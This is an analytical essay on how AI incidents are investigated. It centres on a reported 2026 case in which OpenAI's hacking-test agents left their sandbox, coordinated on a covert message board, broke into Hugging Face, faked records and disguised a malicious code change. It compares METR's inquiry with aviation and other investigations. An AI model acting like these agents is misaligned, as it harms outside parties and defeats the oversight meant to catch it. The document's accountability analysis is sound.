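The alert of 27 June understandably looked harmless. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and scanning a network is an early step in most hacking, so a responder could have taken the scan as a sign that the test was working. But the agents were supposed to attack only their assigned targets, so it mattered where they were scanning. OpenAI has not said whether the responders checked this.

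It is harder to explain why the news about the message board did not spread further. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote in an X post quoted by WIRED that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", referring to the response to the outage. When WIRED asked why staff who knew had apparently not told him, a spokesperson repeated that hindsight could have led to an earlier response.

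OpenAI offers a partial explanation in its technical report, which says that novel behaviour by agents may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That could explain what happened in May. A research team that saw agents swapping notes may have treated it as cheating, which OpenAI calls a common problem in training, rather than as a matter for the security team. It explains what happened in June less well, because the people who traced the scan to the message board were themselves incident responders. Perhaps they closed the case when they decided the test could continue, and the responders on 5 July had no reason to open it. Only interviews with both groups could settle this.

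In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two accounts on Hugging Face by 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to its servers. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* quotes Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, calling this a "clear warning sign". There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI noticed the activity at the time. Better escalation rules help when someone has noticed a problem, but catching this activity would first have required better monitoring.

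### OpenAI's view of its own hindsight

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly in how they judge its response. In the technical report, it says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it uses "should have" instead and adds that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident. By writing "should have", OpenAI accepts that its actual response was wrong, not merely that a different one was possible.

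Some critics reject the excuse that a mistake was obvious only in hindsight. Jake Williams, a security researcher quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), said that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. He called this "nothing short of negligence".

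Fischhoff's results are a reason to be wary of such verdicts, but Williams's argument relies mostly on facts OpenAI had before the attack. By 6 July its responders knew that Artifactory had been taken over and had restricted what agents could do there, so they evidently understood that agents were involved. They could have suspected that the agents would look for another way in without knowing about Hugging Face. The earliest test runs that Wijk and colleagues saw began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 00:06 agents were on the internet again.

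The responders had closed the route they knew about, and according to OpenAI's records, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. Anyone watching could have taken these failures as proof that the repair had worked. A court would have to decide whether the restart was legally negligent.

There is also evidence of a decision by top executives. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that two employees emailed them months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new safeguards followed. The newspaper saw the messages. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

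This account needs the same care as the alerts, because a large company gets many warnings, and after a disaster people remember those that came true. A reviewer would want to see what other security concerns executives received that spring and how they handled them. But if the newspaper describes the reply about the release date correctly, that reply is directly relevant to why the tests ran with so little monitoring. OpenAI's technical report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company says it is still reviewing its processes separately. Reviewers who interviewed the on-call staff but not the executives would probably conclude that the staff needed better rules.

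### The new escalation rules

OpenAI has promised better rules and is drawing up a list, graded by severity, of behaviours that staff must escalate. The list includes attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The rules will apply whether a monitor or an employee notices the behaviour. They will also specify which teams must take part and who can pause a run, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Specifying who can approve a restart would fill the gap in the timeline entry for 7 July.

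The most concrete change is that severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because the agents really were scanning the network. The rule would have stopped the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, but that judgment is much easier to make now that everyone knows what followed.

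OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but hindsight may have helped here too, because during the investigation the company improved the monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved. The monitors may miss an incident that looks different, and a fairer test would use behaviour that the people who tuned them had never seen.

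### When there is too much to read

The agents' part in the events is far better documented than the humans'. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main board. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, they would total about a billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all.

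The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had an AI model do most of the reading. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators ran twelve searches across the whole set for behaviour such as tampering with records or trying to alert a human. In each, the model picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then wrote up the results, and the investigators read selected passages themselves. The computing cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

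Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their AI analysts were unreliable. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the agents' faked actions, which the investigators discovered only in follow-up work. A later search designed to find them still missed some, including those of the agent that had started the message board. The investigators therefore expect the true share of transcripts with faked actions to be somewhat higher than the 7% they found.

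The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look like a routine test. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to check, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A human interviewer also tries to see events as the witness saw them, but has to remember that an action can make sense to the person who took it and still be wrong.

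The model may have misled the investigators on purpose, since copies of it had already worked with other agents to do things they knew were forbidden. The investigators saw no sign of lying but were not confident they would have noticed it.

The investigators had better ways to check whether their evidence was complete. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of another six. If agents in the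 fuller set had written only 95% of all the messages, a random sample of 100 would give a result this good only about 4% of the time.

They tested their estimated times in a similar way, by hiding known times and estimating each one from the known times on either side. Across about 139,000 of these trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Most of the known times were close together, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy where they were sparse.

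Checks like these can show that a transcript is present and roughly when its events happened, but not that the AI understood it. To check that, the investigators read passages themselves, which was slow because the agents' messages made little sense out of context. They found that better instructions reduced some of the AI's errors, and they thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

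Future investigators could measure the AI's errors by planting transcripts with known faked actions among the real ones and counting how many it finds. They could also give a sample of the transcripts to another developer's model and compare the answers. Hugging Face investigated its side of the attack with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. An unrelated model can still misread a transcript, but it has less reason to favor the agents involved.

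## Who controls the investigation

Human investigators can have divided loyalties too, and a company can limit what they find without asking them to lie. Even in an inquiry that a company calls independent, the company may make some of the most important decisions. Readers can check by asking who held each of six powers:

- setting the scope, meaning the questions and the dates
- obtaining evidence, by right or only on request
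- interviewing staff
- paying for the work
- editing the report
- publishing it

Losing one of these powers can matter more than keeping several others. A financially independent investigator who is allowed to see only one week of logs still cannot find out what went wrong the week before.

### What the NTSB can do without permission

The NTSB holds all six powers by law. It decides which questions an investigation covers and how far back to look. After the flight 1282 accident, NTSB investigators traced the missing bolts to work at Boeing's factory months earlier. If Boeing could have limited the inquiry to the day of the accident, the investigators might have established that the bolts were missing but not why.

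Section 1134 of title 49 of the US Code lets National Transportation Safety Board investigators enter property where an accident happened and inspect related records and facilities. Under section 1113, the board can issue subpoenas for documents and witnesses, take testimony under oath and ask a federal court to enforce its demands. A witness may bring one representative, who can be a lawyer, to an interview. Congress funds the board's work. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The members vote on the probable cause, and no company can stop them from publishing it.

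The law also allows the NTSB to publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to comment (Section 1114). Boeing can therefore argue that a passage should stay secret, but the NTSB decides.

In 1975 Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, because investigators may have to criticise the department. The NTSB named the FAA's failings among the contributing factors in its investigations of both TWA flight 514 and Alaska Airlines flight 1282. It cannot fine anyone or order a repair. It makes recommendations, which the department must answer within 90 days but may refuse. The lack of enforcement power limits the NTSB's influence, but it also gives witnesses less reason to fear its investigators.

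Even these powers do not guarantee prompt answers. In March 2024, two months after the accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not given investigators the names of the 25 people on its door team. Boeing supplied names soon afterwards.

### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees and cannot keep a specialist in every aircraft system, so it makes some outside organisations parties to the investigation. To qualify, an organisation's employees, activities or products must have been involved in the accident, and the organisation must supply technical staff who can help. Manufacturers, airlines and unions often qualify. NTSB staff lead the working groups. The parties do not vote on the probable cause or take part in the board's analysis, but each can submit its own proposed findings.

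In return, the parties accept restrictions. Their representatives cannot be lawyers or people who also represent insurers or claimants. The parties may not release investigative information before the NTSB does. Each party sees evidence from the others, so without this rule it could announce only the facts that suited it.

On 25 June 2024, Boeing's head of quality, Elizabeth Lund, discussed the door plug at a press briefing. Two days later, the NTSB said Boeing had "blatantly violated" its regulations and a signed agreement by releasing non-public information and speculating about the cause. The NTSB also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual who had done the work, when its purpose was to find the probable cause.

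Boeing remained a party but lost access to the investigative information. The NTSB barred it from questioning other participants at a hearing that August, though the other parties could do so, and said it would subpoena any records it needed. It also said it would give details to the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing. Boeing apologised. The NTSB could be strict because it had the power to compel Boeing to hand over whatever the company stopped volunteering.

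A more basic weakness of the party system is that the organisations with the best expertise often have the most to lose. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a RAND Corporation study for the NTSB, found an inherent conflict of interest when a party is also a likely defendant in lawsuits over the accident. It recommended that the NTSB use independent experts more.

Boeing took part in the investigation of USAir flight 427, a 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people on board. The company argued that the pilots might have caused the rudder movement that brought the aircraft down, while the pilots' union blamed a malfunction. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. Boeing did not get the finding it wanted, but one case is not enough to tell how often a party's arguments succeed when the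 evidence is more evenly balanced, or how much they delay the findings.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR has no legal powers over AI companies, so it has to negotiate for each item on the list. The table compares three arrangements from 2026. Wijk and colleagues describe the terms of the OpenAI inquiry, and Anthropic describes the terms of the inquiry into its own incidents. The terms for the evaluators now working inside Anthropic come from a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

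| Power | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR on Anthropic's incidents, agreed in September | METR staff inside Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates; the two sides agreed on seven questions | Four incidents, with transcripts from outside the period when they happened | Continuing assessment of risks, incidents and practices |
| Evidence | OpenAI supplied transcripts; no direct access to its systems | "Wide-ranging access" | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
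| Interviews | Nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information | Terms not disclosed; METR has asked AI companies for private interviews |
| Payment | No fee, but free computing credits | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; Anthropic supplies office space and hardware |
| Editing | OpenAI could remove non-public information and comment on the draft | Not disclosed | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions |
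| Publication | METR published, subject to redactions | Not disclosed | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto over its findings |

Google and Meta also gave METR non-public information for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026. The assessment covered the risk from AI agents across four companies and did not investigate a particular failure.

The scope was the weakest part of the OpenAI inquiry. OpenAI chose 26 June as the start because, by its account, an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Both dates make sense for a study of the attack, but the investigators could not check whether an agent had gained that access earlier. The dates also excluded the messages that agents had exchanged since May and their later takeover of more of OpenAI's systems.

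The seven questions were narrower still. Six were about the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they had cooperated or hidden what they did. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. That was a fair question because many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, whether the company was investigating it properly, or whether its planned repairs would help. The investigators could explain much of what the agents did, but they had no mandate to ask why managers had let the tests restart on 7 July.

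Their interviews had the same limits. They asked to speak to researchers investigating the incident, and those interviews would not have shown what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June.

Anthropic's September agreement covers more material. It concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic had disclosed three of them in July after an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The outside inquiry was therefore useful before METR reported anything, because preparing for it made the company look again at its own evidence.

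The September agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. If the work began in September, the first eight weeks ended by 25 November at the latest. The signed agreement does not appear to be public, and METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early December, so it is unclear what Anthropic could remove from the report. In a letter released by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full and to give a date. They also complained that Anthropic had refused to provide information they requested.

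The October arrangement gives METR wider access inside Anthropic, with exceptions that include legally privileged information. American companies often have a lawyer direct the technical investigation after a cyberattack. If Anthropic did the same after an incident, METR could have employee-like access and still not see the frankest account of what went wrong. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has used privilege in this way. An agreement could reduce the risk by requiring the company to give investigators all the underlying facts, whoever collected them.

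Evaluators work under quite different arrangements. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to NDTV. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, while SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in the lowest.

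### Goodwill as a form of payment

Wijk and colleagues took no fee from OpenAI, in line with METR's policy, but accepted free computing credits for the analysis. METR says it is funded by donations. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR's arrangements seem to protect it reasonably well from financial pressure. The credits are less of a concern because the investigators spent them on reading OpenAI's transcripts.

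Access is harder for METR to do without. OpenAI and Anthropic choose who reviews them, so an investigator who embarrasses one company may not get another invitation from it or its competitors. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies and that they had been aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledged that this had affected judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and sharing more data when they asked.

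The investigators also corrected the report and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Some of this is normal editing, and a company is often the first to spot a factual error. But readers cannot see whether the investigators softened a passage or moved a finding from the opening to a footnote. Giving feedback may therefore let a company make a finding less conspicuous, even if it cannot delete it.

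The published findings are good evidence that the investigators did not simply repeat OpenAI's account. The investigators disputed OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive, described the gaps in their own evidence at length, and reported that agents had faked parts of their records. The footnote's admission is a reason to be more careful about what the report leaves out or plays down than about the facts it states.

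Some outside critics objected that the investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the activity, and that they relied on an AI model that had taken part in the attack. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when the first data proved inadequate, so they spent six days on site instead of the planned two. The return visits made the report much better, but OpenAI did not have to offer them, whereas Boeing did not get to decide whether the NTSB could come back after flight 1282.

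Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. The day before Anthropic announced its October arrangement, METR proposed terms for all developers that included private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or access limits. If every investigator asked for the same terms, a company could not easily find a more accommodating one.

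### What a redaction statement can tell readers

When a company removes passages from a report before publication, readers may not know that anything is missing, or whether it mattered. METR therefore puts a redaction summary statement at the top of its reports. Under METR's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and the two sides then tried to agree on wording that described the gap. The statement tells readers whether OpenAI removed anything else that was important to the conclusions.

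The wording depends on what happened. The first report in the table is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the third is its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and the last is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

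| Report | Companies | Substance of the redaction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | No further important redactions beyond those noted in the text |
| The July attack | OpenAI | No further important redactions beyond those noted in the text |
| Review of the risk report | Anthropic | The text describes all the important redactions |
| Research acceleration | Anthropic | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

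A report can be cut substantially even when it comes with a reassuring statement. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed them to publish only thirty. They had to paraphrase others, and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators did not need that context for the questions they had agreed to answer, but a reader who wanted to know whether the training had encouraged the attack would have wanted it.

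METR's assessment of Anthropic's research shows how much more a company can remove. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material included analysis of obstacles that might keep AI from speeding up research much further. Readers can learn that METR saw no major obstacle but cannot check its reasons. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

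Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument about research methods, but it applies less well to an incident report, where the most useful facts are often who received an alert and what they did about it.

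Cotra (2026) gives a different kind of answer in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which she wrote in her own name a month after the OpenAI report she co-authored. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for the public to rely on an evaluator's judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, so evaluators have no agreed standard to check a company against, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. Aviation investigators are easier to trust when they describe a metal fracture, because other engineers know how to test the claim.

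METR was still able to make some useful information public despite the redactions. In August, Anthropic had publicly said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned of the difference only because an outsider had read both versions.

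A redaction statement covers only what the investigators saw. Readers cannot learn from it that the company never handed over a document or that a question was out of scope, so Wijk and colleagues listed those limits separately. The statement also depends on the investigators' opinion of what was "important", which makes the option to challenge a redaction in public useful.

### Investigators with legal powers

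After the July attack, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would ask whether an agent might have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, and whether the company's fixes would address the cause. To test an explanation, researchers could retrain a model without some of its training data and see whether the behaviour disappeared. The OpenAI agreement did not cover any of this.

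METR's proposal would give investigators more information, but a company could still refuse to cooperate. A standing public investigator could have the NTSB's powers to demand records and question witnesses. The newsletter secureainow cites nuclear power as a precedent in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, arguing that the United States did not wait for a reactor to melt down before setting up an independent regulator that could inspect facilities and see proprietary information.

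Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, partly because the two jobs conflicted. The example supports having an independent investigator for AI failures, but the government made the change late, years after a reactor near Detroit partially melted down in 1966.

In 2022 the US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts modelled partly on the NTSB but without the power to issue subpoenas. Microsoft cooperated with its inquiry into a 2023 intrusion, and in 2024 the board reported that the intrusion had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Voluntary cooperation can therefore produce a harsh report. But in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while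 they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators already on site could have the logs copied within hours of an alert, before a repair erased them, which no outside investigator managed in July. They would also know the company's systems well enough to ask for the right logs.

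Evaluators who approved a test's safeguards should probably not lead the investigation if those safeguards fail, because they would be witnesses. METR could face this difficulty, since it assessed risks at OpenAI and Anthropic before it investigated their incidents. Public bodies can also have accidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident that happened while it was testing one of Anthropic's models. A separate investigator would be free to examine the evaluators' decisions, as the NTSB is free to examine the FAA's.

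### Objections to a public investigator

Trade secrets are the companies' most obvious concern. An investigator looking for the origin of a behaviour in training would need to see methods that cost a great deal to develop and competitors would like to copy. But investigators can see a secret without publishing it. Congress could copy section 1114 and let a company object to publication while leaving the decision to the investigator. It could also make leaks a crime. The companies would still have to trust the government more than they trust a nonprofit they chose themselves.

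Security is a stronger objection to moving evidence than to examining it. A copy of a dangerous model on a government server would give thieves another target, and the transcripts of the July attack contain working methods for breaking into computers. METR's investigators avoided this problem by working at OpenAI's offices. A public investigator could do the same and keep hashes of the evidence, so that the company could store the material but not alter it unnoticed. But the company would still control the building and computers, so the investigator would need the right to bring its own tools and work unobserved.

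Few people can do this work, and AI companies can usually pay them much more than a government can. Three people carried out the OpenAI inquiry, and six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. A small agency could borrow experts through a party system. For the July attack, it could have named as parties OpenAI, Hugging Face, the developer of Artifactory and the academics who had built the hacking test. The same investigators would then have received Hugging Face's server logs and OpenAI's transcripts under the same rules. OpenAI could have supplied its expertise without choosing the dates, and any party that briefed reporters early would have risked being sanctioned as Boeing was.

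RAND's criticism would apply at least as strongly to AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an investigator would struggle to find an expert who knows as much as their employees but has no ties to any of them. Universities and nonprofits could supply some of the independent experts that RAND wanted in aviation, if they had enough computing power to test the parties' claims.

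A legally powerful inquiry might also be slow. OpenAI and METR agreed terms on 29 July, and the report came out 28 days later. The NTSB took more than 17 months to determine the probable cause of the flight 1282 accident. AI companies release new models every few months, so a report that took that long might describe systems no longer in use. The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation could take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish the basic facts. The NTSB already works in stages. It published a preliminary report on flight 1282 about a month after the accident, and it can issue urgent recommendations before the final report.

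An investigator could not examine every incident this thoroughly. METR's spring report alone documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, many of them presumably minor. The law would need to specify which events the investigator must take on, such as any in which an agent breaks into an outsider's systems, and let the investigator choose among the rest. If companies decided which events were serious enough to investigate, they would regain control of the scope.

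A public investigator would also be open to political pressure. In May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, who sued over the dismissal. An AI investigator might have to criticise a company whose products the government uses, or a test run by a government laboratory. Fixed terms, a budget that the regulator cannot cut and a duty to publish would make interference harder. None of these safeguards would have protected the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was created by executive order and which Congress had never established in law.

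## Publishing the account and correcting it

In February 1989 a cargo door tore off a United Airlines Boeing 747 soon after it left Honolulu, and nine passengers died. The door fell into the Pacific, and the NTSB concluded in 1990, without having examined it, that someone had closed it without latching it properly. Searchers then recovered the door from more than 14,000 feet of water. The evidence pointed to an electrical fault that had moved the latches after staff closed the door. In 1992 the NTSB issued a second report to replace the first. Both reports are public, so anyone can compare them.

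A changed account can therefore be a sign of good work, but organisations also rewrite accounts to protect themselves. Someone who sees only the latest version may not be able to tell which happened.

### Why accounts change

Accounts change for several reasons, and new evidence is the best one. Witnesses' memories change as they talk to colleagues and read the news, so investigators keep each person's first account separate. Lawyers remove guesses, private information and anything a court might treat as an admission. Managers may ask for a gentler description of their own decisions. Companies worry more about their reputation once they have publicly denied something, because a correction then also shows that the denial was wrong.

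One edit can have both good and bad motives. Suppose an engineer writes, "We ignored the alert because the release date was close," and a lawyer changes this to "Staff assessed the alert and decided to continue." The lawyer may be right to object to "ignored", since the staff may have looked at the alert carefully. But the edit removes the release date, which is what the company most needs to know about. A fairer edit would be "Staff looked at the alert and let the test continue. Two of them said the release date influenced the decision."

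### Five questions about a change

These questions help to separate a correction from narrative management.

| Question | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the organisation date the change? | Readers can compare the change with what the organisation knew at the time | A dated change can still be false |
| Did it give a reason? | Others can check the reason | "For clarity" can hide almost anything |
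| Can readers still find the old version? | They can see exactly what changed | The old version may survive only in private files |
| Does the evidence support the new version? | A true correction should survive a check | The organisation may hold all the evidence |
| Do all the changes favour the organisation? | Honest mistakes should sometimes go the other way | A correction can be both flattering and true |

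It takes several corrections to judge whether they tend to favour the company. If honest errors were equally likely to make a company look better or worse, six independent corrections would all favour it only about 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). But real errors may not be so balanced. A company that assumes the worst in its first notice will mostly make later corrections in its own favour, while one that starts out too optimistic will mostly make unfavourable ones. The direction of the corrections is a reason to look more closely at the evidence, but it cannot show on its own whether the errors were honest.

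### Hillsborough

A crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield on 15 April 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters, the last of whom died in 2021. South Yorkshire Police was responsible for crowd control. Afterwards the force told officers to write down their recollections instead of making the usual notebook entries. Its lawyers reviewed these accounts before the force sent them to the public inquiry led by Lord Justice Taylor.

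The Hillsborough Independent Panel, which the government had set up to examine the records, later compared the original statements with the final ones. Its report, *Hillsborough* (2012), identified 164 substantially amended statements. In 116 of them (71%), the amendments removed or altered comments unfavourable to the police.

The lawyers said they were removing opinion and hearsay. This is normal with witness statements, and if most of the officers' opinions were critical, even an impartial lawyer would have deleted mostly criticism. A good test of their impartiality would be whether they were equally strict with opinions that helped the police. Even if they were, a safety investigator would want many of the deleted opinions. For example, an officer's opinion that nobody seemed to be in charge is also evidence about how well commanders were communicating.

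Members of Taylor's team knew that lawyers were vetting the statements, but bereaved families and the public could not see what had changed. The panel could count the amendments 23 years later only because the originals survived in the archives. Despite the editing, Taylor concluded in August 1989 that the main reason for the disaster was a failure of police control. In 2021 a judge stopped the trial of two retired officers and the force's former solicitor. He ruled that Taylor's inquiry was not a court, so altering statements prepared for it could not amount to perverting the course of justice.

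### Air New Zealand flight 901

On 28 November 1979 an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight to Antarctica flew into Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. New Zealand's chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, mainly blamed the captain for continuing at low level when the crew were unsure of their position. In 1981 Justice Peter Mahon, who led a royal commission, found that the main cause was that the airline had changed the flight's route without telling the crew. The airline's briefing had shown the pilots a route down McMurdo Sound, well to the west of the mountain. Hours before the flight, its navigation staff changed the destination in the computer by about 27 miles, which put the mountain on the route.

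Mahon also thought that airline staff had coordinated their evidence to hide the mistake, and he described what he had heard as "an orchestrated litany of lies". He was suspicious partly because the chief executive had ordered staff to gather the documents into a single file and destroy spare copies. The chief executive said he had wanted to prevent leaks, but an outsider could not easily confirm that only spare copies had been destroyed.

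The airline challenged the finding of a cover-up. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, ruled in October 1983 (*Mahon v Air New Zealand*, reported in 1984). The judges held that Mahon had no evidence that could prove an organised deception. He had also failed to warn the people he accused, so they had no chance to answer. The case did not cover his finding about the cause of the crash, which still stands.

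People who share an interest may give similar, self-serving accounts without agreeing to. Five suspicious answers to the questions in the table would justify asking who edited a document and why, but an investigator needs evidence that people agreed on a story before alleging a conspiracy. The accused should also see the allegation before publication. Mahon did not give them this chance, which let the airline shift the argument from its conduct to his.

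### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first public statement said the taxi braked hard but left out the dragging, which its writers apparently did not yet know about. By the next morning many employees had seen video of the dragging, but Cruise kept giving reporters the earlier account.

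That day Cruise staff met city officials, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the full video at these meetings. Poor internet connections had probably prevented officials from seeing all of it clearly. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by then, but nobody mentioned it aloud, and Cruise left it out of its written report to NHTSA. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

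In its January 2024 report, Quinn Emanuel criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive them. Ten months later, in a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission.

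Readers asking only the five questions would have missed much of this, because Cruise did not update its account as it learned more. A statement that was honest when made can become misleading overnight in this way, so readers should also compare the date when an organisation learned something with the date when it told anyone.

### OpenAI's changing account

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. It later added updates dated 28 July, 29 July and 26 August to the top of the announcement page and left the original description below them. The table shows the main changes across that page, OpenAI's talk of 5 August and the two accounts it published on 26 August.

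| Subject | 21 July | Later accounts | How OpenAI marked the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | "Even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 July: a research prototype never intended for release. 26 August: comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Dated update in July that refers to the earlier wording; no note about the August description |
| Agents' motive | To find the test's solutions | 26 August: many already had an answer and wanted to satisfy the scorer | Not presented as a correction |
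| First signs | OpenAI's security team found the activity; no date | 5 August: agents' activity in May. 26 August: what staff noticed in May and June | Not presented as a correction |
| Other services | Not mentioned | 28 July: agents used four accounts on four other services | Dated update |

"Pre-release" suggested that customers might soon use the model that had led the attack. The July update removed that worry, but OpenAI did not explain why it had used the term, which is still in the text below the update. The August description also sounds less alarming than "even more capable", but the two are compatible because "scale" refers to size, and a model of similar size can be better at a particular job. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had trained this model for persistence and working with other agents.

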